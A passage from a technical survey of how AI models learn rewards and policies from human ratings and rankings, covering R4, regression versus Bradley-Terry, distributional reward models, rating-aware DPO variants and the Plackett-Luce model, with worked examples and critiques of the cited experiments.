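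White and colleagues set the boundaries from the number of ratings in each class. If a person rates five segments bad, three neutral and two good, the method sorts the ten predicted returns from lowest to highest and puts one boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth, and the other halfway between the eighth and ninth. The model then always places five segments in the lowest class, and the loss corrects it when they are the wrong five. A strict annotator's "good" therefore covers a smaller part of the range than a lenient annotator's.

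Twenty non-experts spent 30 minutes rating single clips on a two-level scale and 30 minutes choosing between two clips, in random order. They gave 14.0 ratings per minute and 8.7 choices, so White and colleagues conclude that a choice takes 62% more time. But each choice involves two clips, so people got through 17.4 clips per minute when choosing and 14.0 when rating. On the two tasks with a measurable score, ratings trained the robots about as well as choices or better. Ratings did consistently better when the team counted only the three best participants, but this selection depended on the results. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips on scales with two to eight levels. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight, though each scale had only three runs.

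### R4 and the ranking error

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, do without boundaries. Their method, R4, draws one segment from each class at every training step. If the classes have numbers from 0 to $n-1$, a segment's class number $c_i$ is also the rank it should have among the $n$ segments. The loss is the mean squared difference between this number and the segment's predicted rank $\hat{k}_i$:

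$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \big(\hat{k}_i - c_i\big)^2$$

For three segments in classes 1, 2 and 0 with predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3 = 0.67$. Exact ranks change in jumps, so they give no useful gradient for training the reward model. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have exact ranks 1, 0 and 2 and soft ranks 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

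R4 never compares two segments from the same class, so its loss neither pulls them together nor forces them apart. The earlier method does pull them together. Kharyal and colleagues write that it draws every segment towards the midpoint of its class, even if the person preferred some of them to others. This is roughly true of the middle classes, but in the top class the loss keeps falling as $R$ rises to 1, and in the bottom class as $R$ drops to 0, because the $R^2$ terms in the formula for $Q_i$ cancel.

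R4's guarantee holds if people rate without error, the reward model can represent their true reward, and the soft ranks equal the true ranks. The rewards that minimize the loss are then exactly those that place every segment above all segments from lower classes. A second theorem allows small errors in the soft ranks, up to about 0.39 for five classes. The true reward is therefore always among R4's solutions, which is not certain with the earlier method.

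This guarantee is modest, since a loss that counted wrongly ordered pairs would have the same solutions. It also doesn't determine how far apart the returns are. Returns of 1, 2 and 3 for bad, neutral and good segments satisfy it as well as returns of 1, 2 and 100 do. R4 therefore discards any information about distances that the ratings might contain, whereas squared error keeps it by assuming that adjacent ratings are equally far apart.

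Kharyal and colleagues also show that with noisy ratings the loss favors the order of the average ratings, so R4 can still find the right order if better segments get higher ratings on average. Their analysis ignores how the method draws its segments, which could matter in practice. Some people in their study put only one segment in a class. Every training step needs a segment from each class, so that segment appears in every step, and an error in its rating has far more influence than an error in the rating of a segment from a large class.

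The study had eight participants, who chose their own number of levels, between 4 and 12. The team trained reward models on 100 ratings from each person, once with R4 and once with the earlier method, and then trained a robot on each reward model. A higher return is better:

| Task | People | R4 | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move an arm to a target and hold it there | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 |
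| Hopper: move forward on one leg | 6 | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences are statistically significant despite the small groups, but letting people choose their own scale may have favored R4. Participants used more than six levels on average, and in the team's simulations, more levels made the earlier method worse but hardly affected R4. The study also did not collect pairwise comparisons from the same people. With simulated feedback, R4 achieved higher final returns than the earlier method and three comparison-based methods in four of six tasks, but such feedback contains no human error.

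### Two contests on the same responses

For language models, squared error is the usual loss for ratings, and two studies have compared it with Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2's responses. Wang and colleagues argued that a fair contest needs the same prompts and responses for both methods, and that annotators should give each kind of feedback directly, because converting ratings into choices loses small preferences. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on helpfulness ratings, on comparisons, or on both in turn. For comparisons they used the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which gives strong preferences more weight. These are the RewardBench scores:

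| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, squared error | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well. Overall scores have a sampling error of about half a point, and the team also used RewardBench itself to pick the best of several saved versions of each model.

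The gain from combining them is only slightly larger than this error, but a further experiment supports it. When the team replaced the real comparisons in the second stage with pairs derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than with ratings alone. The real comparisons therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack, which fits the finding that annotators often prefer one of two responses with equal ratings. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave only 92.2, probably because Bradley-Terry rewards can be as low as −35, so training towards ratings between 0 and 4 starts with very large errors.

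In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the same data with 40 smaller models, from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Regression scored higher for 37 of them, and its average score was 75.6, compared with 62.6 for Bradley-Terry. They suggest that the gap narrows for stronger models and could vanish at 70 billion parameters, which would reconcile the two studies. Their own scores don't support this, since the average gap is about 5 points for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 16 points for those with 6 billion or more.

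Regression may have done better because the comparison data exclude pairs of responses that annotators could not tell apart. Wang and colleagues removed the 22% of pairs with no overall preference and another 10% on which annotators disagreed strongly. They kept the ratings of these responses in the regression data, so regression learned from about 10,000 pairs and Bradley-Terry from about 6,800. Regression could also learn that two responses may be equally good, which the remaining comparisons never show.

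But both studies excluded these pairs, so the exclusion alone cannot explain why regression beat Bradley-Terry in only one of them. More pairs would not necessarily have helped Bradley-Terry. When Wang and colleagues put the disputed 10% back, their combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. A fairer comparison would train Bradley-Terry on the undecided pairs as ties and use a test that includes ties, unlike RewardBench.

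Two other differences favored regression. Both studies trained twice on the ratings but only once on the comparisons, because Wang and colleagues found that a second pass made Bradley-Terry overfit. Regression therefore processed about three times as many responses in total. Ahrabian and colleagues also used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores how strong a preference is. In the larger model, the plain loss scored only 1.2 points lower than the scaled loss, a much smaller difference than Ahrabian and colleagues' average gap of 13.

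The most likely explanation is that many of the small Bradley-Terry models did not train properly. RewardBench's Chat category is easy because it pairs good responses with bad ones, yet Falcon3-7B scored 96.6 with regression and 50.6 with Bradley-Terry, no better than guessing. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 97.5 with the Bradley-Terry loss and the same comparisons, so the data contained enough information for these easy cases. Ahrabian and colleagues also report more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues got a better result from a small model, reaching 80.2 with a margin loss on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 68.7 here. The second contest is therefore good evidence that small models learn more reliably from ratings, but weak evidence that ratings contain more information.

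### Predicting a distribution over quality levels

If half of the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, squared error is lowest at a prediction of 3, a rating that nobody gave. A response that everyone rates 3 gets the same reward. A model that predicts a distribution of ratings can distinguish the two.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) estimates such a distribution from its quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings do not exceed. The loss used to learn it multiplies the error by 0.9 when the prediction is too low and by 0.1 when it is too high. Several quantiles together outline the distribution. Dorka estimates a distribution for each attribute and combines them into a single distribution of rewards.

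The distribution hardly improved the model's ability to rank responses. Dorka's 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, and a similar model that predicts single numbers scored 90.8. The distribution is more useful for training a policy, because it allows a penalty for responses that some people find very bad. Dorka replaces the average reward with the utility

$$U = \mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big]$$

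where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on low rewards. With $\lambda = 1$, the response that half of the annotators rate 1 and half rate 5 has the same utility as one that everyone rates about 1.7. A policy trained with this utility gave fewer extremely bad responses than one trained with an ordinary reward.

How well the spread reflects disagreement depends on the data. HelpSteer2 removed outlying ratings and averaged the rest, which hides most of the disagreement about a response. In such data, a wide distribution mainly means that responses that the model represents similarly received different ratings.

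*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gets a distribution of ratings from comparisons. A language model reads a prompt and a response, and the method takes the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token and rescales them to add up to one. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the distributions for the preferred and rejected responses, and the two ratings are independent, the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating is

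$$P = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_w(s) \sum_{t<s} p_l(t)$$

Training minimizes $-\log P$, and the final reward is the mean of the distribution. If the preferred response is equally likely to be rated 7 or 8, and the rejected one 6 or 7, then $P$ is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If the ratings are certain to be 8 and 7, the loss is zero, so the rewards need not differ by more than one level. The same 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher on every benchmark in the paper when trained with this loss than with Bradley-Terry.

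The paper interprets a wide distribution as uncertainty and one with several peaks as possible disagreement among annotators. But a distribution can also be wide only because training paired the response with equally good ones. If two responses are both certain to get an 8, neither can get the higher rating, so $P$ is zero and the loss is infinite. When annotators had to choose between two equally good responses and split evenly, training has to spread out the ratings so that each response sometimes gets the higher one. For example, spreading both evenly over all nine levels gives each a 44% chance.

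An extension of the method, region flooding tuning, labels each response good, normal or bad. Good responses should be rated 7 to 9, normal ones 4 to 6 and bad ones 1 to 3. For a pair of good responses, the loss counts only outcomes in which both ratings are between 7 and 9 and the preferred response is rated higher. The rejected response should therefore be rated no lower than 7, but the method still cannot treat the two as equal.

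These labels improved the calibration of the scores more than the ranking of responses. Calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Its average score on three benchmarks rose only from 68.5 to 68.9, and its RewardBench score fell from 91.3 to 88.9. The paper attributes the mixed results to errors in the labels, which came from an AI model and received simple manual corrections.

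As a further test, experts selected 100 high-quality and 100 poor responses. The model with the extra labels scored most of the high-quality responses between 7 and 9 and most of the poor ones between 1 and 3. But the experts chose clear cases, so the test gives little evidence of how well the model scores responses of middling or disputed quality, where a distribution should be most useful.

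## Putting the rating gap into policy training

Developers who have ratings can use them to train the policy without first fitting a reward model. Ordinary DPO ignores the rating gap, so in the Everest example it treats the pair A and B (both good, with a gap of 1) the same as the pair A and C (a gap of 4). Viano and colleagues worked out two ways to include the gap. One adds the rating to the reward, and the other treats the gap as a noisy measurement of the true difference in reward.

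### Rating DPO

Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the rating of a response, $g$ the rating gap of a pair, and $\Delta_\theta$ the difference between the pair's implicit rewards:

$$g = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l), \qquad \Delta_\theta = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)$$

In this notation the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta)$. Rating DPO starts from the same penalized objective as RLHF, but adds the rating to the unknown reward $r$ that explains the annotators' choices:

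$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, \hat r(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more weight. The best policy has the same form as before, with both rewards in the exponent:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta \,+\, \hat r(x,y)/\beta_1}}{Z(x)}$$

Solving for $r$ gives

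$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, \hat r(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in $r$ between the two responses, so $Z(x)$ cancels again and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, g\Big)$$

Rating DPO is the margin loss with a separate margin for each pair, proportional to the pair's rating gap. In the main experiments $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ were both 0.1, so the margin equaled the gap. The DPO loss is 0.69 when the implicit rewards are equal. Rating DPO has the same loss when they differ by 1 for A and B, and by 4 for A and C. At the start of training, it pushes A and B apart with a strength of 0.73 and A and C with a strength of 0.98, while DPO pushes both pairs apart with a strength of 0.50.

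As in any margin loss, training can push the reward difference past the margin, and the loss is lowest at a finite difference only if annotators sometimes disagree. If 73% of them prefer A to B, their choices imply a reward difference of 1. With a rating margin of 1, the average loss is lowest at $1 + 1 = 2$. If 98% prefer A to C and the margin is 4, the best difference is $4 + 4 = 8$. When ratings and choices agree, Rating DPO therefore counts the same difference twice. Doubling every reward changes the best policy as much as halving $\beta$ does, so part of the method's effect may come from a weaker penalty for leaving the reference model. The theoretical guarantee accounts for this by using a penalty of $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$, which is 0.05 here, but the experiments compared the method with DPO at 0.1.

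A variant, Rating IPO, does have a target. It builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims at a fixed difference of one half between the implicit rewards. Rating IPO moves that target by the scaled gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIPO}} = \Big(\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, g - \frac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = \beta_1$, the target is 1.5 for A and B and 4.5 for A and C.

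### The rating gap as a measurement

The maximum-likelihood version, ML-RDPO, needs a statistical model of the ratings. It assumes that the rating gap follows a normal distribution around the true reward difference with variance $V$, and that for a given pair, the error in the gap is independent of which response the annotator chooses. The probability of seeing both the choice and the gap is then a product, and its negative logarithm is a sum:

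$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta) + \frac{(\Delta_\theta - g)^2}{2V}$$

The first term is the DPO loss and always pushes the implicit rewards apart. The second pulls their difference towards the rating gap, more strongly when $V$ is small. The two balance where

$$\Delta_\theta = g + V\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$$

With $V = 1$, the target is 1.23 for the gap of 1 and 4.02 for the gap of 4. With $V = 0.01$, the value in the main experiments, the targets are 1.003 and 4.000. Here the choice moves the target by less than 0.01, so the method learns almost entirely from the ratings.

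### Related losses

Without the DPO term, the maximum-likelihood loss becomes Distilled DPO, which Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, introduced with a reward model's scores in place of ratings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = (\Delta_\theta - g)^2$$

It has the same form as the loss that Whitfill and Slocum use with willingness to pay. Fisch and colleagues wanted a finite target because DPO has none when each pair appears once in the data and the policy is flexible enough to fit every pair. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero. This can happen even if the preferred responses also become very unlikely and the policy mostly produces text that is not in the data. A larger $\beta$ slows this process but does not change what the policy converges to.

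They prove that if the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses, minimizing the distillation loss gives exactly the policy RLHF is meant to produce. They then trained summarizers on data in which a reward model, standing in for annotators, preferred the longer summary in anywhere from 20% to 80% of pairs. Distillation did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and better on biased data, especially with an added penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model.

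NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 with a reward-aware loss because DPO made the model unlearn rejected responses that were only slightly worse than the chosen ones (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). The loss converts the gap $g$ between the reward model's scores for the two responses into a probability, $p = \sigma(\eta g)$, where $\eta$ sets the scale. It measures how far the probability implied by the policy, $\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$, is from $p$. Apart from a constant, this is the soft-label loss with labels from a reward model. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO is the special case in which every gap is infinite.

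*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) proposes another margin loss. It assumes noisy rewards whose difference follows a logistic distribution, and maximizes the probability that this difference exceeds an offset, usually $\log g$, where $g$ is the rating gap. A gap of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a smaller gap gives a negative offset, which weakens the push to separate the two responses' rewards.

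The table compares these losses for the two Everest pairs, with $\beta = \beta_1$, $V = 0.01$ and $\eta = 1$. The initial push is how strongly the loss separates the implicit rewards at the start of training. Its values can be compared only within a row, because the learning rate also affects the step size.

| Method | Loss | Target, gap 1 | Target, gap 4 | Initial push, gap 1 | Initial push, gap 4 |
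|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta)$ | none | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating DPO | $-\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta - g)$ | none | none | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| DPO with an offset | $-\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta - \log g)$ | none | none | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Rating IPO | $(\Delta_\theta - g - \frac{1}{2})^2$ | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Distilled DPO | $(\Delta_\theta - g)^2$ | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
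| ML-RDPO | $-\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta) + 50(\Delta_\theta - g)^2$ | 1.003 | 4.000 | 100.5 | 400.5 |
| Reward-aware loss | soft label, $p = \sigma(g)$ | 1 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Distilled DPO and the reward-aware loss have the same targets but handle large gaps differently. If the rating gap is 8 and the implicit rewards already differ by 4, the gradient with respect to that difference has size 8 under Distilled DPO but only about 0.02 under the reward-aware loss, because differences of 4 and 8 both imply a near-certain preference. The reward-aware loss is therefore less sensitive to an exaggerated gap, but the policy also learns less from a large gap that is real.

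MaPPO, short for maximum a posteriori preference optimization, does not fit in the table because its loss depends on more than the difference between the implicit rewards. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, scale the gap to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply only the rejected response's implicit reward by it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - g\,\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

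Dividing the Everest gaps by 4 gives 0.25 for A and B and 1 for the pair with C. The pair with C therefore gets ordinary DPO. For A and B, the push down on B is a quarter as strong as the push up on A.

Lan and colleagues present the gap as prior knowledge about rewards, but this justifies their loss less well than DPO's derivation justifies the DPO loss. They chose a prior that leads to this loss and note that other forms would also be acceptable. The formula also weights the two implicit rewards differently, so $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, and their derivation leaves out the remaining term, $(1-g)\,\beta \log Z(x)$.

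The main example for MaPPO is a pair of correct solutions to a simple division problem, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred solution from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. The log-probability of the rejected solution, which was also correct, still fell from −43.4 to −321.1 with MaPPO, compared with −443.2 with DPO.

### What accurate ratings add in theory

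Viano and colleagues compare how far each method's policy may fall short of the best policy, given a certain amount of data. Let true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, let $N$ be the number of pairs, and let $|\Pi|$ be the number of policies that training can choose from. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out constants, DPO's shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{C \cdot E_{\text{DPO}}}, \qquad E_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{R^2 e^{4R} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

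where $C$ measures how well the data cover the responses that a policy might give. For ML-RDPO, $E_{\text{DPO}}$ gives way to the smaller of itself and

$$E_{\text{rating}} = \frac{(R^2 + V)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The rating guarantee doesn't have the exponential factor. If $R$ rises from 1 to 2, the DPO guarantee requires 218 times as many pairs, while the rating guarantee requires at most four times as many. This is because choices hardly distinguish large differences in reward from very large ones, whereas a rating gap with normal noise distinguishes a difference of 5 from one of 6 as easily as 0 from 1. But these are worst-case guarantees, and DPO may need far fewer pairs in practice.

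Rating DPO has a similar guarantee without any assumption about how rating errors are distributed. Its shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{C \cdot \min\{E_{\text{DPO}},\, \text{Err}(\hat r)\}}$$

up to constants. $\text{Err}(\hat r)$ is the average squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward gap, over pairs drawn in the same way as the training data. "Accurate" here means accurate about gaps. A rater who gives every response two points too many has no error, but one who doubles every gap does. Nothing ensures that one point on an annotator's scale equals one unit of Bradley-Terry reward, so in practice $\beta_1$ has to convert between the scales as well as express trust in the ratings.

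Since $\text{Err}(\hat r)$ does not shrink as the dataset grows, ratings help Rating DPO most when comparisons are scarce. With enough comparisons, $E_{\text{DPO}}$ falls below $\text{Err}(\hat r)$ and the ratings no longer improve the guarantee. If the ratings are poor, the guarantee is no worse than DPO's, but only if $\beta_1$ is set to $\beta \cdot \text{Err}(\hat r)/E_{\text{DPO}}$. Developers don't know either error, so they have to find $\beta_1$ by trial.

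Three assumptions support these results:

- Normal errors: ML-RDPO needs rating gaps that are correct on average, with normal noise that is independent of the choice. UltraFeedback violates the independence assumption, because its choices and its gaps come from the same GPT-4 scores.
- Coverage: $C$ is large if some policy often gives responses that are rare in the data. For a policy that always gives a response making up 1% of the data, $C$ is at least 100, which makes the bound at least ten times as large as with $C = 1$. An extra penalty can replace this worst case with the coverage of the best policy alone, but it sometimes made training unstable.
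- A rich policy class: the policy must be able to represent the best solution for any reward between 0 and $R$. It can then adapt to each prompt separately, which rules out the trade-offs between prompts behind Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem.

### Results with UltraFeedback ratings

Viano and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback with nine methods, including all those above except DPO with an offset. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the resulting policies' responses with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Rating DPO had the highest win rate with all three models on Arena-Hard, and came second or third with each on AlpacaEval. There, ML-RDPO was best with Mistral and Zephyr, and the reward-aware loss was best with Llama.

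The team chose $\beta_1$ and $V$ by trying five values of each on Zephyr and AlpacaEval, which is also one of the six combinations. The choice mattered a great deal for Rating DPO:

| $\beta_1$ | Margin for a gap of 1 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11.7% |
| 1/10 | 1 | 23.4% |
| 1/40 | 4 | 17.8% |
| 1/100 | 10 | 16.0% |
| 1/125 | 12.5 | 15.2% |
| Reference model, before training | – | 15.1% |

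The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.5 points, so only one of the five settings, 1/10, was clearly better than no training. With $\beta_1 = 1$ the margins are small and the loss is close to ordinary DPO's, yet training lowered the win rate. This suggests that the learning rate, which was also used for DPO, was poorly suited to DPO on this model, and that a better-tuned DPO would have been a stronger baseline.

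Tuning may also explain why ML-RDPO beat Distilled DPO. At $V = 0.01$ the two have almost the same targets, so the recorded choices can hardly account for the difference. But the team trained Distilled DPO with a learning rate ten times lower, because Distilled DPO needed the lower rate to get good results.

The team retuned the competing methods for three smaller models from the SmolLM2 family. Rating DPO won more than 90% of comparisons with the reference model at every size. Against the other methods, it was clearly best at 1.7 billion parameters, roughly level with Rating IPO and the reward-aware loss at 360 million, and behind both at 135 million. The best $\beta_1$ for the largest of these models was 0.005, which gives the ratings twenty times as much weight as the setting for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The theory does not explain why model size should matter.

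The earlier studies also found gains, but with weaker comparisons. After DPO, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 with the reward-aware loss in three rounds. Its score on a test of following exact instructions rose from 61.7% to 79.9%, and its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 88.5% to 92.3%. These rounds used 300,000 examples, compared with 160,000 in the DPO stage, and NVIDIA did not report results for three more rounds of DPO instead. Lan and colleagues report that MaPPO raised a Mistral model's AlpacaEval win rate to 30.6%, from 18.2% with DPO, but Rating DPO and ML-RDPO did better than MaPPO on average in the nine-method comparison.

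### Wrong and missing ratings

Viano and colleagues tested Rating DPO with wrong ratings by swapping the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in 10% or 30% of the pairs and retraining the Llama model. With $\beta_1 = 1/10$, the win rate hardly changed. With $\beta_1 = 1/40$, which gives the ratings more weight, it fell quickly as the share of swapped pairs grew. When they added random noise to the scores, the two settings did about equally well at low noise, but $\beta_1 = 1/10$ did better at high noise.

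The loss helps explain this robustness. A swap makes the margin negative, which weakens the push but never reverses it. For a pair with a gap of 1, the initial push falls from 0.73 to 0.27 at the more cautious $\beta_1 = 1/10$, so the policy still learns from the choice. At $\beta_1 = 1/40$, it falls from 0.98 to 0.02, and the pair has almost no effect. With Distilled DPO, the same swap would change the target from 1 to −1 and train the policy to favor the worse response.

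The test corrupts the scores but leaves the choices correct, which makes it easier than coping with real errors would be. UltraFeedback's choices come from its scores, so a GPT-4 mistake large enough to reverse the gap would also reverse the choice.

When some pairs have no ratings, ML-RDPO omits the squared-error term for them. In a test with Mistral, it did better than DPO even when only half of the pairs had ratings. The choices and ratings can come from entirely different prompts. Rating DPO needs a gap for every pair, so developers would first have to train a model to predict the missing ones.

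### Human ratings and absolute scores

All the UltraFeedback results rely on ratings from one AI model and verdicts from another. Because the choices come from the same ratings, these experiments test whether keeping the size of GPT-4's rating gap helps, compared with keeping only its sign. They do not test whether human ratings add useful information to human choices.

Amini and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, with the log of the rating gap as the offset. GPT-4 picked this model's summaries over a DPO model's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five levels of sampling randomness. The average is 53.6%, but each figure comes from only 100 prompts and has a sampling error of about five points. The gains were clearer when a classifier supplied the scores. With 8,000 or 9,000 training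 pairs, DPO barely reduced a model's toxicity, while DPO with an offset cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as DPO with an offset.

None of these losses uses the absolute level of the ratings. A pair rated 5 and 4 has the same gap as a pair rated 2 and 1, so every method here trains on them the same way, although both responses in the first pair are good and both in the second are poor. A finite target limits how far training separates two responses, but it does not determine whether their probabilities should rise or fall. Viano and colleagues see an advantage in needing only the gap, since it is weaker feedback than two separate ratings. They leave the use of absolute ratings as an open problem.

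## Rankings of several responses

To train on ratings, developers have to decide what a step on the scale means. Rankings need no scale because annotators order the responses without scoring them. Training on rankings does require a statistical model of how likely each order is, given the rewards of the responses.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The usual choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to any number of responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e^r$. If $y_1$ is the top response and $y_k$ the last, then

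$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Suppose the Everest responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A comes first with probability $7.39/(7.39+2.72+1) = 0.67$, and B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.49. The reverse order has a probability of 0.02.

To train a policy directly, developers replace each reward with the implicit reward $s_i = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_i)$. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels at every step, as it does in DPO, and the loss is

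$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so the six orders of three responses are equally likely and the loss is $\log 6 = 1.79$. Choosing A over B and C pushes A's implicit reward up with a strength of 0.67 and pushes B's and C's down by 0.33 each. Choosing B over C pushes B's up and C's down by 0.50. The net push is 0.67 up for A, 0.17 up for B and 0.83 down for C. These numbers would be the same if B were nearly as bad as C, because a ranking doesn't record how much better one response is than another.

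### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers can also split a ranking of $k$ responses into its $k(k-1)/2$ pairs and use ordinary DPO. This is simple, but it counts some information more than once. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, yet DPO treats that pair as a third independent judgment. Three independent choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular and can't occur in a ranking. A ranking of three responses therefore carries at most 2.6 bits of information instead of 3, and a ranking of five at most 6.9 instead of 10. One mistake can also make several pairs wrong. If an annotator wrongly puts the worst of five responses first, four of the ten pairs are wrong.

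If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, each pair taken alone follows Bradley-Terry. Splitting rankings into pairs then still leads to the right rewards given enough data, but it uses the data less efficiently. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) compares the two methods on rankings of five responses, with the same number of training steps. It uses Spearman correlation to measure how well the policy's order of new responses matches the correct order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was slightly higher with the Plackett-Luce loss than with splitting, at 0.113 versus 0.100 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.453 versus 0.448 for one with 7 billion.

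Splitting a complete ranking into pairs has the advantage that every pair appears exactly once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example where this matters, with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. When all pairs were equally common, DPO made the best response the most likely. When the pair with rewards 1 and 0 was ten times as common as each of the others, DPO made the best response the least likely.

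### Two candidates that are nearly the same

In the Plackett-Luce model, the odds of ranking one response above another do not depend on what else is in the list. This follows from the assumption that the annotator's errors about different responses are independent. That assumption is implausible for nearly identical responses.

Take two almost identical good responses with a reward of 1 and a poor one with a reward of 0. In a pair, a good response beats the poor one 73% of the time. With all three in the list, the chances of coming first are:

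| Assumption | Each good response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce: separate errors | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| The same error for both copies | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Under Plackett-Luce, adding a copy of the good response lowers the poor response's chance of ranking first from 27% to 16%, as if the annotator judged each copy independently. But an annotator who undervalues one copy will probably undervalue the other too, so the poor response should still come first 27% of the time, with the copies sharing the rest.

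Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to such first choices gives a reward difference of $\log(0.366/0.269) = 0.31$ instead of 1. With four copies, each comes first only 18% of the time, so the poor response gets a higher fitted reward than any of the good ones. Fitting the model to complete rankings of the three responses overestimates the difference at 1.33, because both copies beat the poor response together and the model counts this as two separate successes. Splitting the rankings into pairs is a cruder method, but here it gives the correct difference of 1.

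This matters because developers often sample all the candidates from one model. Five samples may contain the same answer in different words, or repeat the same mistake. The nested logit model from economics handles such cases by letting similar options share some of their noise. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) mentions it as an alternative but does not include it in the experiments.

### Ranked choice preference optimization

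Tang and Feng's ranked choice preference optimization (ICLR 2026) turns almost any statistical model of rankings into a training loss by inserting the implicit rewards into the model and maximizing the probability of the recorded rankings. It also accepts top-$k$ feedback, in which the annotator orders only the best $k$ responses. In that case, the Plackett-Luce loss stops after $k$ choices and doesn't compare the remaining responses with each other.

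Besides Plackett-Luce, they used a Mallows model. Such models assume that one central ranking $\mu_0$ is correct and that other rankings $\mu$ become less likely with their distance $d$ from it:

$$P(\mu) \propto \varphi^{\,d(\mu,\,\mu_0)}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1$$

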